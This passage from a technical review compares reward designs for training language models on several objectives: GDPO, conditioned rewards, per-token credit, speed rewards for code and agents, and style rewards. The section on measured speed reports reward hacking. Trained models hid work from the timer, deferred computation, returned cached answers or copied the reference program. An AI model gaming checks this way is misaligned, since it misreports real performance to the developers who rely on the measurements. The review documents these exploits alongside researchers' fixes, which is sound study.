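| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation distinguishes a reward of one point from a reward of two, but the model trained this way never learned the format and scored 0% on it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in reward scales may also have contributed, since correctness spans six points and format only one. When all four rollouts are equally correct, ordinary GRPO enlarges the remaining difference in format reward, while the version without the division leaves it small.

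In the mathematics experiment, three models trained for 500 steps, receiving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives their results on AIME, where answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, so the models had plenty of room to finish even before this training.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
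| | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, every trained model was less accurate than the one it started from, but GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more answers within the limit. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer over-length answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, and those four all involved the two stronger models. The claim in *GDPO* that the method "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore too strong for accuracy. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

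In the programming experiment, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on the share of tests passed and on length, with the length reward paid only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without crashing. These are averages over four test sets:

| Training | Tests passed | Over 4,000 tokens | Crashed or failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
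| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With three rewards, GDPO passed no more tests than GRPO, but its answers were shorter and its code crashed less often. Adding the third reward to GDPO lowered the crash rate by about seven points, but it also lowered the pass rate by more than one point. A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong output, so a reward for running competes with the reward for being correct.

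### The easier reward comes first

In the mathematics runs, the model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, whichever algorithm trained it, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO the smallest model's correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps.

One remedy is to give length less weight, which Liu and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-R1-7B. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the length limit. On AIME, the share moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A likely reason is that weights matter only where two rewards conflict. At any positive weight, a short answer still scores higher than an equally correct long one, so the policy can raise its reward by shortening answers until nearly all of them fit within the limit.

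A *conditioned reward* works better. The model earns the point for length only if the answer is also correct, which changes the order of the four possible outcomes:

| Answer | Plain sum | Length weighted 0.5 | Length conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

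With the plain sum, the policy can earn a point by giving a short wrong answer. Halving the weight halves the prize but doesn't remove it. Conditioning removes it completely, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME changed accordingly:

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
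| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last row shows the best result in the experiment, with slightly higher accuracy than before training and far fewer long answers. The accuracy gain amounts to less than one question on a 30-question exam, so the safer conclusion is that conditioning prevented a loss. On the other four tests, conditioning changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. It also does not reward the model for keeping wrong answers short, which may explain some of the answers that still exceeded the length limit.

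Conditioning also made the weights more useful. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers rose steadily, as a developer would expect. Developers seem to need to decide which quality comes first before adjusting how much the other one counts.

A reward can also be conditional on length instead of correctness. Ye and colleagues used an image-captioning reward for good language that counted only when the caption's length was within a set range, and they tested several ranges. With only an upper limit, of three times the reference caption's length, captions shrank to about 80 words on average, apparently because shorter captions contain fewer mistakes. A lower limit of half the reference length stopped this. The upper limit also mattered a lot, since raising it from two to three times the reference length lowered the score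 in head-to-head comparisons from −19.0 to −62.7.

### Independent tests of separate normalisation

Ye and colleagues also extended the argument about lost information from yes-or-no rewards to continuous ones. They proved that if a developer adds the rewards before normalising them, two rollouts in the same group with the same total get the same advantage, whatever the other rollouts are. A caption scoring 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for language then gets the same advantage as one scoring 0.3 and 0.9. Normalising each reward separately usually gives the two captions different advantages, because the spread of each reward affects how much it counts.

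The difference between the two methods was largest in an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, with equal weights on the rewards for accuracy, coverage and language.

| Measure | Untrained | Summed before normalising | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Usefulness for answering questions | 70.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
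| Head-to-head comparisons | −34.0 | −71.8 | −12.0 |

Adding the rewards first produced a model worse than the untrained one on all three measures.

Other tests are less favorable to GDPO. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, compared it with GRPO on three tasks, repeating each run with different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation across runs. MRTPO is the paper's own method.

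| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |
| Tool calls by real users, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
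| Tool calls by real users, Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |

GDPO's average is higher in five of the six rows, but often by less than the variation between runs. Separate normalisation seems to help modestly in these tasks, far less than Ye and colleagues saw in captioning.

Normalising rewards separately cannot repair a bad reward. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without using correct answers. One reward measured how many rollouts agreed on an answer, and the other measured how confident the model was in the words it generated. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward. Separate normalisation fixed the imbalance, but the model still degenerated around step 240, because a model can become confident and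 consistent without being right. Adding a penalty on the few tokens that were narrowing the model's choices fastest kept training going for all 340 steps.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training logs, is the most negative report. It lists four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline that gave secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. It attributes this to normalising five rewards separately, which it says diluted the signal for correctness. Two of the runs also crashed, became unstable or ran out of memory, so they provide little evidence about the method. Still, the recommendation to condition secondary rewards on correctness is consistent with Liu and colleagues' best result.

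*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised rewards, so good scores on the others can make up for an unsafe response. Normalising the rewards separately prevents one from accidentally dominating the others, but it does not give any of them priority.

### Giving each reward to the tokens that earned it

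Like GRPO, GDPO spreads the advantage evenly over a rollout's tokens. If a tool call has the right inputs but lacks a required tag, the penalty for the missing tag therefore also falls on the inputs. Zhai and colleagues introduced MRTPO in October 2026 to assign each reward to the tokens responsible for it.

MRTPO uses the information that each checker relied on, such as the required format, a reference answer or an error message. After the model has written its response, MRTPO feeds the response back through the model with all this information in the prompt, then again with one checker's information removed. It records how much the model's prediction changes at each token. If removing the format instructions changes the prediction mainly at the tags, the format reward belongs on the tags.

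For reward $k$, let $q_{k,t}$ be the change at token $t$ and $\bar{q}_k$ the average change over the response. MRTPO multiplies the token's share of the advantage by

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. A token whose prediction changes by four times the average gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and one whose prediction doesn't change gets half. The multipliers average 1, so the response as a whole gets the same credit as it would without them.

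The method seems to find the right tokens. When an instruction asked for a particular closing phrase, about 40% of the measured change fell on that phrase, which made up 4% of the tokens. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the multipliers within each response, the advantage over GDPO disappeared, so it depends on which tokens get the larger multipliers, not only on the multipliers being uneven. In tool calling, the small model used the required format in 97% of test cases after ten training steps, compared with 2% under GDPO, although the final accuracies were close. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

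On database queries, one model's responses were also 40% shorter than under GDPO, even though training didn't reward brevity. Zhai and colleagues suggest that reasoning unrelated to the query received less of the reward for correctness. If this holds up elsewhere, it would be an attractive way to cut padding.

Style rewards are harder to assign to particular tokens. MRTPO cannot do this for length, because no particular tokens make a response too long. A rubric item such as "flatters the customer" does apply to particular words, but Zhai and colleagues tested only rewards that a program can check. Rhythm or consistency of tone may be a quality of the whole response, in which case it is correct to spread the reward evenly across the tokens.

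### Weights that change during training

Models also learn some rewards faster than others. Once 98% of rollouts have the right format, the remaining failures may be accidental, but GDPO magnifies them because the standard deviation is small. *SAW* (2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward, this is about 0.14 when 98% of rollouts succeed and 2 when 20% do, so more weight goes to rewards the model has not yet learned.

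*SAW* reports consistent improvements with both GRPO and GDPO. Zhai and colleagues found that adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy on database queries from 71.6% to 72.2% for the 7B model but lowered it from 67.3% to 65.9% for the 3B model. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts for correlations between rewards, shows that its adjustment is compatible with GDPO but doesn't claim that it always helps.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) rewards progress on the Pareto front. One version gives a larger reward when the current checkpoint achieves a combination of accuracy, conciseness and clarity that no earlier checkpoint matched. Other checkpoints still receive some reward, because giving them none made responses longer and less accurate. The experiment is better evidence about combining scores than about clarity, since its clarity reward checked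 for explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". For some comparisons, the paper reports only the fastest of three runs, so those results don't show how reliable the method is.

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) choose new reward weights for every group of rollouts. Their method, GRAB, finds the non-negative weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1 and minimise $\alpha^\top C \alpha$, where $C$ is the correlation matrix of the rewards in that group. This keeps redundant rewards from being counted twice. For example, if two rewards are perfectly correlated and a third is uncorrelated with both, the third gets a weight of 0.5 and the other two share the remaining 0.5.

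In one experiment, researchers trained a 4B model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for format, accuracy and length. The table shows results from two of their tests, averaged over three runs. In the first test, the model has to locate an event in a video, and in the second it answers multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Events located | Tokens | Questions correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
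| GRPO, equal weights | 40.6% | 846 | 65.6% | 4,388 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 41.6% | 770 | 65.6% | 4,186 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 42.9% | 931 | 68.0% | 4,310 |
| One length weight, adjusted during training | 40.2% | 556 | 65.7% | 3,806 |
| GRAB | 43.4% | 579 | 67.7% | 3,736 |

Doubling the weight on accuracy gave higher accuracy than GDPO on all nine measures in the full comparison, but also longer answers. So weights can matter a good deal, despite what Liu and colleagues found when they lowered the weight on length. GRAB roughly matched the hand-tuned weights with 13% to 39% fewer tokens and needed no search for the best setting. But it sets its weights according to how the rewards vary together, not what users value, so a developer who cares far more about accuracy than brevity would still have to express that preference elsewhere.

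### Leaving the choice until the model is in use

All these methods settle on one compromise before anyone uses the model. Training a separate model for each set of weights avoids this but quickly becomes expensive. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper option called *rewarded soups*. The developer trains one model for each reward, starting from the same parameters $\theta$, and then averages the finished models' parameters:

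$$\theta(w) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta_m$$

To get a model that is mostly helpful and a little funny, the developer might average the parameters of a helpful model and a funny one, with weights of 80% and 20%. This takes seconds and no further training. It works only if parameter settings between the two models also produce good text, which is plausible when both have moved only a short way from a shared starting point. Bone Soups, a 2025 successor by Xie and colleagues, trains the models on mixed rewards before averaging them, so that they are closer to the compromises users want. Another method, by Shi and colleagues, averages the models' predictions for each next token instead, but has to run every model for every token.

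*LEMUR* (2026) reports a case where averaging failed. It trained two controllers for a simulated running robot, one for a teacher who weighted two goals 60/40 and one for a teacher who weighted them 40/60. The controllers had the same starting parameters and similar goals, yet every average of the two performed poorly for both teachers. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to make averaging work, but these were small networks without a language model's pretraining, so the result does not show that averaging fails for text.

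The alternative is to train one model that takes the weights in its prompt. DeepSeek's effort setting does something similar for a single trade-off. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, extended the idea to qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their method, MAESTRO, puts an instruction like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's message and trains the model on a sum of the rewards weighted in those proportions.

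The model must be trained on many different weights, and the best selection depends on the qualities involved. Training mainly on balanced weights was enough when harmlessness competed with helpfulness, but it collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could offer when humour competed with helpfulness. Training on extreme weights restored that range. MAESTRO therefore shifts the selection throughout training towards the weights on which the current model scores worst. A low score may also mean that a combination is inherently difficult, in which case more training on it will help less.

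MAESTRO achieved the best Pareto front on most of the tasks, which involved up to three qualities. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights. Because MAESTRO still trains on weighted sums, it is not designed to reach balanced policies where the Pareto front curves inward.

Letting users set the weights also makes more sense for some qualities than for others. A user can reasonably ask for more humour or less detail. But Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a question about making a bomb, and a developer is unlikely to want the user to decide how much harmlessness counts in the answer.

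## Experiments that reward faster code and quicker agents

A program's running time is very close to what its users want to reduce, whereas a token count is only a proxy for a reader's time. Training for correctness alone does little to reduce running time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of real software projects on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speed-up.

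### Building a speed reward

Much of this research concerns GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 180 tasks from KernelBench. Each task in this benchmark comes with a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The scoring procedure compiles the model's kernel, runs it on random inputs and compares the results with the reference program's. If they match, it times the kernel. The reward is

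$$S = c\left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{base}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one, and the fraction is the speed-up over the reference. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference earns 2.3, one that runs at half the speed earns 0.8, and a wrong one earns nothing, however fast it is. Baronio and colleagues also tried paying for kernels that merely compiled, but the model then concentrated on getting kernels to compile, whether or not they were correct.

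When the model had one attempt per task, the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps, partly because a kernel that failed over a single typo earned nothing. The researchers then gave the model four attempts in a row and showed it the result of each before the next. Each attempt's reward was its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If three attempts score 0, 0.8 and 2.3, the first earns a reward of 0.69 even though its kernel was wrong, because it led to better ones.

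The models were tested on 100 new tasks, with 16 series of eight attempts at each task. An unsolved task counted as a speed-up of zero.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speed-up, best kernel per task | Mean speed-up, best kernel per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Trained on series of attempts | 82% | 1.10 | 0.40 |

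The improvement is large, but a mean speed-up of 1.10 required picking the fastest of 128 kernels for each task. Only 43% of the tasks had a kernel at least as fast as the reference.

### Noise, hardware and the choice of baseline

Suppose four correct kernels and the reference all take 10 milliseconds, but the timer records the kernels at 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2. Their measured speed-ups range from 1.02 to 0.98. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.27, 0.62, −0.64 and −1.26. These advantages come entirely from timing noise, yet they are about as large as the ones that separate right answers from wrong ones.

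Real timing errors can be much worse. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, their rankings against human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a small delay could determine the ranking. The researchers moved the timing to separate machines, wrote tests with larger inputs and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a related safeguard for machines that each run more than 2,500 test environments at once. Jobs that need accurate timing take priority over background jobs and don't share a processor core with them.

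In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to write GPU kernels. They used the speed-up itself as the reward and measured it even more carefully. They gave each test its own GPU and ran the reference and new kernels in random order, because whichever runs second benefits from a warmed-up processor. They repeated this for 30 minutes, divided the measurements into seven batches and took the median of the batch averages. Any speed-up above 3x, or more than twice the previous record, had to hold to within 10% on another GPU.

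The baseline matters too. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds is twice as fast as a 10-millisecond reference but slower than an optimised version that takes 4. In a group of correct kernels, changing the baseline multiplies every speed-up by the same factor, which GRPO's division removes. But the baseline still affects how much speed counts relative to correctness in Baronio and colleagues' formula, and how impressive the final result looks. Li and colleagues report these speed-ups for a model trained on A100 GPUs:

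| GPU | Baseline | Mean | Median | Tasks sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ordinary PyTorch | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| A100 | PyTorch with automatic compilation | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| A100 | CUDA Graph, which reduces the cost of launching kernels | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |
| H100 | Ordinary PyTorch | 3.85 | 1.32 | – |
| RTX 3090 | Ordinary PyTorch | 2.51 | 1.18 | – |

The medians better represent a typical task, because a few very large speedups, the largest 120-fold, raise the means. One 64-fold speedup came from replacing a full matrix multiplication with scaling, which gives the same result when one of the matrices is diagonal. That speedup is real, but it owes as much to a wasteful reference program as to the model's skill.

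Li and colleagues also compared stages of training. A model trained only to write working kernels reached a mean speed-up of 1.36. Adding GRPO with the speed reward raised this to 2.41, and showing the model two earlier programs with their scores as well raised it to 3.12. However, training and evaluation both seem to have used KernelBench's 250 tasks, so these gains are weaker evidence about new tasks than the results of Baronio and colleagues' test.

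### Measured speed without real speed

In an early run, 82 of the 250 programs in *CUDA-L1* moved work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the benchmark's timer did not cover. This made them appear 18 times as fast, although the calculations were no faster. Other programs made the problem smaller, or postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. Some returned a stored answer to an earlier input, and that answer was occasionally close enough to pass.

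Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing exploit, so they changed the measurement. The timer kept running until all the work finished, and a separate check confirmed that the output existed before the timer stopped. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work. When a reward jumped, a second model compared the program with a database of known exploits.

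They also limit each normalised reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so that no single program can dominate an update, whether or not its speed-up is genuine. They chose 1.5 because a 1.5-fold speed-up is already substantial, but this confuses a ratio of running times with a number of standard deviations.

A smaller model that Baronio and colleagues tried often called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Such a copy is correct and about as fast as the original, so it earns a reward of about 1.3. If it is the only success in its group, it gets the largest possible advantage, and copying quickly becomes more common. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the slow ones in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's own functions for the calculation.

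*Dr. Kernel* (2026) treats "lazy optimization" as a separate problem from reward hacking. Its training environment checks for hacking and also includes a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, to direct training towards real speed-ups. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) checks programs before running them and rejects any that bypass the required kernel. It times the rest only after they pass every correctness test.

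The most thorough fix is to time the whole system from outside. The benchmark *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in a complete AI system and measures how long a separate client waits for a response. Hidden work then either lengthens the wait or makes the output wrong. Using this measurement as a training reward would probably take a lot of compute, since each one requires running the whole system.

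### Faster programs in general

Speed rewards can also apply to ordinary programs. *Afterburner* (2025) trained a model to improve a program repeatedly, using results from running it. The reward was the sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Chambon and colleagues note that the code became more efficient overall, but the share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

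In their own study, the model had the harder task of writing a fast program in one attempt. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 1,000 competitive-programming problems for 10,000 steps and tested it on 302 others. A program counted as fast if it was correct and ranked among the fastest half, or by a stricter measure the fastest 30%, of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct and in fastest 30% |
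|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Average running time, paid only if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Speed ranking on a sliding scale, paid only if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correctness and a speed threshold, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed threshold alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
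| Single reward for being correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

As with length, adding the rewards together gave wrong answers some reward, and many more programs came out wrong. The crudest reward worked best. It gave a correct program that missed the speed threshold the same score as a wrong one. Chambon and colleagues think coarser rewards work better because they filter out some of the timing noise. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for kernels. Four reward levels (−1, 1, 2 and 3) worked significantly better than the raw speed-up, which depends heavily on how hard an operation is to optimise.

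Chambon and colleagues say their method preserves correctness, which is roughly true for the 7B model. But with Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness was 60.0% after training on the improved tests alone and 55.7% with the speed threshold. Another 32B model fell from 29.8% to 25.8% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark. The researchers point out that LiveCodeBench's tests are too short to reward efficient code.

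They also asked a language model to classify why the speed-trained model's programs ran faster or slower than those of a model trained only for correctness. In 47% of the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model won by handling input and output better. Small savings such as tighter loops decided another 34%. Only 13% were wins in which running time grew more slowly with input size, compared with 22% when the best human programs faced the same opponent. These shares are approximate because the language model identified the faster program only 68% of the time. Faster input handling saves real time and doesn't exploit the timing measurement, but the result would disappoint a developer hoping for better algorithms.

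### Agents that work in parallel

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and its running time includes reading, writing, running tools and waiting for results. When several agents work at once, the total work can differ from the time the user waits. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash for this kind of teamwork. A lead agent can create teammates, assign them tasks and exchange messages with them while they all edit the same files.

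The reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty on *derived latency*. To calculate this latency, DeepSeek represents the run as a graph in which each event points to the events that depend on it. An event's duration is the time its tokens would take at fixed reading and writing speeds, plus the measured time of any tool it used. The derived latency is the total duration of the longest path, since the job can't finish before the events on that path do.

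Suppose the lead spends 10 seconds planning and 20 seconds combining the results, with 100 seconds of work in between.

| Who does the work in between | Longest path | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| The lead, alone | 130 s | 130 s |
| Two teammates at once, 60 s and 40 s | 90 s | 130 s |
| Two teammates at once, 50 s each | 80 s | 130 s |
| Two teammates, the second waiting for the first | 130 s | 130 s |
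| Two at once, plus a third repeating 50 s of the work | 80 s | 180 s |

The penalty favours an even division of work and discourages unnecessary waiting. Using fixed token speeds makes it less sensitive to server load, which would otherwise reintroduce noise. But as the last row shows, duplicated work adds nothing to the penalty if it stays off the longest path, whereas a penalty on total tokens would count it. The collaboration bonus could encourage this waste, because creating a teammate and sending it messages might earn the bonus whether or not the teammate is useful.

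DeepSeek compared teams of agents with single agents under time limits. On 172 programming tasks from ProgramBench, 13.6% of team runs met a strict standard after one hour, compared with 12.8% of single-agent runs. After eight hours, the figures were 30.0% for teams and 20.4% for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of software tasks, the average score after 20 hours was 32.9% for teams and 28.2% for single agents.

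DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the strongest team set-ups it observed with the strongest single-agent ones available, but did not include a team trained without the latency penalty. Teams might have scored higher even if the penalty had no effect, because several agents can do more work in an hour than one.

### What a timer leaves out of the code

Optimising code for speed can make it harder to reuse. Chambon and colleagues found that their trained models tended to remove class wrappers and other interface structures, which slow a program slightly but which other software may need in order to call it. They attribute this partly to training tests that accepted the stripped programs, and suggest training the models to follow instructions or requiring them to preserve the interface. Baronio and colleagues warn that their measured speed-ups are accurate only for the input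 sizes they tested on H200 GPUs, so a kernel might need retuning if the input size changes.

A test can check that an interface still works, but it is much harder to test whether another programmer could understand the code well enough to change it. Neither research team's reward includes a proxy for how understandable the code is, though a rubric item for clarity could serve as one.

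## Experiments that reward style and writing quality

Response time and token counts don't measure the quality of prose, so most rewards for style depend on a judge of some kind. Counting still works for a few features of style, the simplest of which is the language of the text.

### Keeping to one language

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the target language. If the target is Chinese, reasoning with 180 Chinese words and 20 English ones earns 0.9. DeepSeek adds this number to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, and they tie only when the wrong answer's reasoning is entirely in Chinese and the correct answer's reasoning contains no Chinese.

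To test how the reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the resulting text as more readable, but the experiment measured the share of words in the target language and benchmark scores, not whether people could follow the reasoning. The formula also lowers the reward when a Chinese explanation includes an English technical term, even where a Chinese reader would expect the English word.

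The tendency to use English can be much stronger than this. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a small model trained to reason in several languages. When the researchers removed its language reward, accuracy went up, but the model answered every question in English. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the reward did harm, even though without it some users would have received correct answers they couldn't read.

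### Classifiers as judges of style

To measure qualities that word counts don't capture, such as formality, researchers have used a *style classifier*, a network trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is in a given style. Early work applied classifiers to *style transfer*, rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning.

*Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (2020) uses a classifier's probability $s$ as a proxy for style. To make a sentence more formal, for example, training minimises $-\log s$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this loss by 0.59, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.10. Most of the reduction therefore comes from fixing sentences that are clearly in the wrong style.

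A model can satisfy a style classifier with text that loses the original meaning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) guards against this with a weighted sum of three scores, for style, preserved meaning and fluency. As an example, here are two formal versions of "gimme the report" with made-up scores.

| Rewrite | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Equal weights | Style weighted 4 |
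|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please send me the report." | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| "I remain, Sir, your obedient servant." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The useful rewrite scores highest when the weights are equal, but with a style weight of 4, the second rewrite does, even though it no longer contains a request.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) uses a classifier's score on the finished text as the reward for each style and combines the scores using weights that change. With two styles, multiplying the scores instead of adding them would favour texts that show both. A text scoring 0.95 for formality and 0.15 for humour has a higher sum than one scoring 0.5 on each, but a lower product (0.14 against 0.25).

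A classifier also needs many examples of each style, so it is poorly suited to one person's style. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained a scorer that reads one or a few samples of someone's writing and rates how closely a new text matches them. The scorer compared pairs of texts. The matching text was either something else by the same author or the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The other text came from a different author or from a language model, which was sometimes imitating the author. They used reinforcement learning to train the scorer rather than a model that writes. The reward was 1 for rating the matching text higher, 0 for failing to, and −1 for badly formatted output.

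Li and colleagues tested the scorer on authors absent from its training data, including in unfamiliar genres such as blogs and chat logs. They report that it beat other reward models of similar size and matched much larger ones. This test is more objective than most in this field because who wrote a text is a matter of fact. But the synonym pairs also teach the scorer that a near-copy of the sample is a good match, so a policy trained against it might learn to reuse the author's sentences.

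### A composite reward for long texts

Good writing is harder to define than any single style. *DeepSeek-R1* identifies writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward model. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily. They wanted a model that could write coherent texts of several thousand words, and they used three rewards. The first is for length. Another language model reads the request and predicts a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. If the range runs from $L_{\text{lower}}$ to $L_{\text{upper}}$, a text of $\ell$ words earns

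$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \ell/L_{\text{lower}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{lower}} \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le \ell \le L_{\text{upper}} \\ \dfrac{L_{\max}-\ell}{L_{\max}-L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length at which the reward reaches zero. An essay of 1,350 words would earn 0.5. The instructions for predicting the range contain an odd choice, since they turn "no more than 2,000 words" into a range of 1,800 to 2,000. A user who sets a maximum therefore gets a model that has learned to fill it, and a tight 900-word answer loses half the reward.

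The second reward is for writing quality. It comes from a reward model that Wu and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human comparisons between pairs of texts. The model scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness, but not detailed factual accuracy. The third reward checks that the output has a planning section followed by an answer, and penalises repetition. Wu and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before averaging the three, as *GDPO* does, so that length and format cannot outweigh quality.

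The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the planning section. For the final model, they continued pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, before 150 steps of reinforcement learning. WritingBench scores texts from 1 to 10 against criteria written for each prompt. Arena-Write compares a model's texts with those of six other models and turns the wins and losses into an Elo rating, as in chess.

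| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic long texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same, after further pretraining (LongWriter-Zero) | 8.69 | 1447 |
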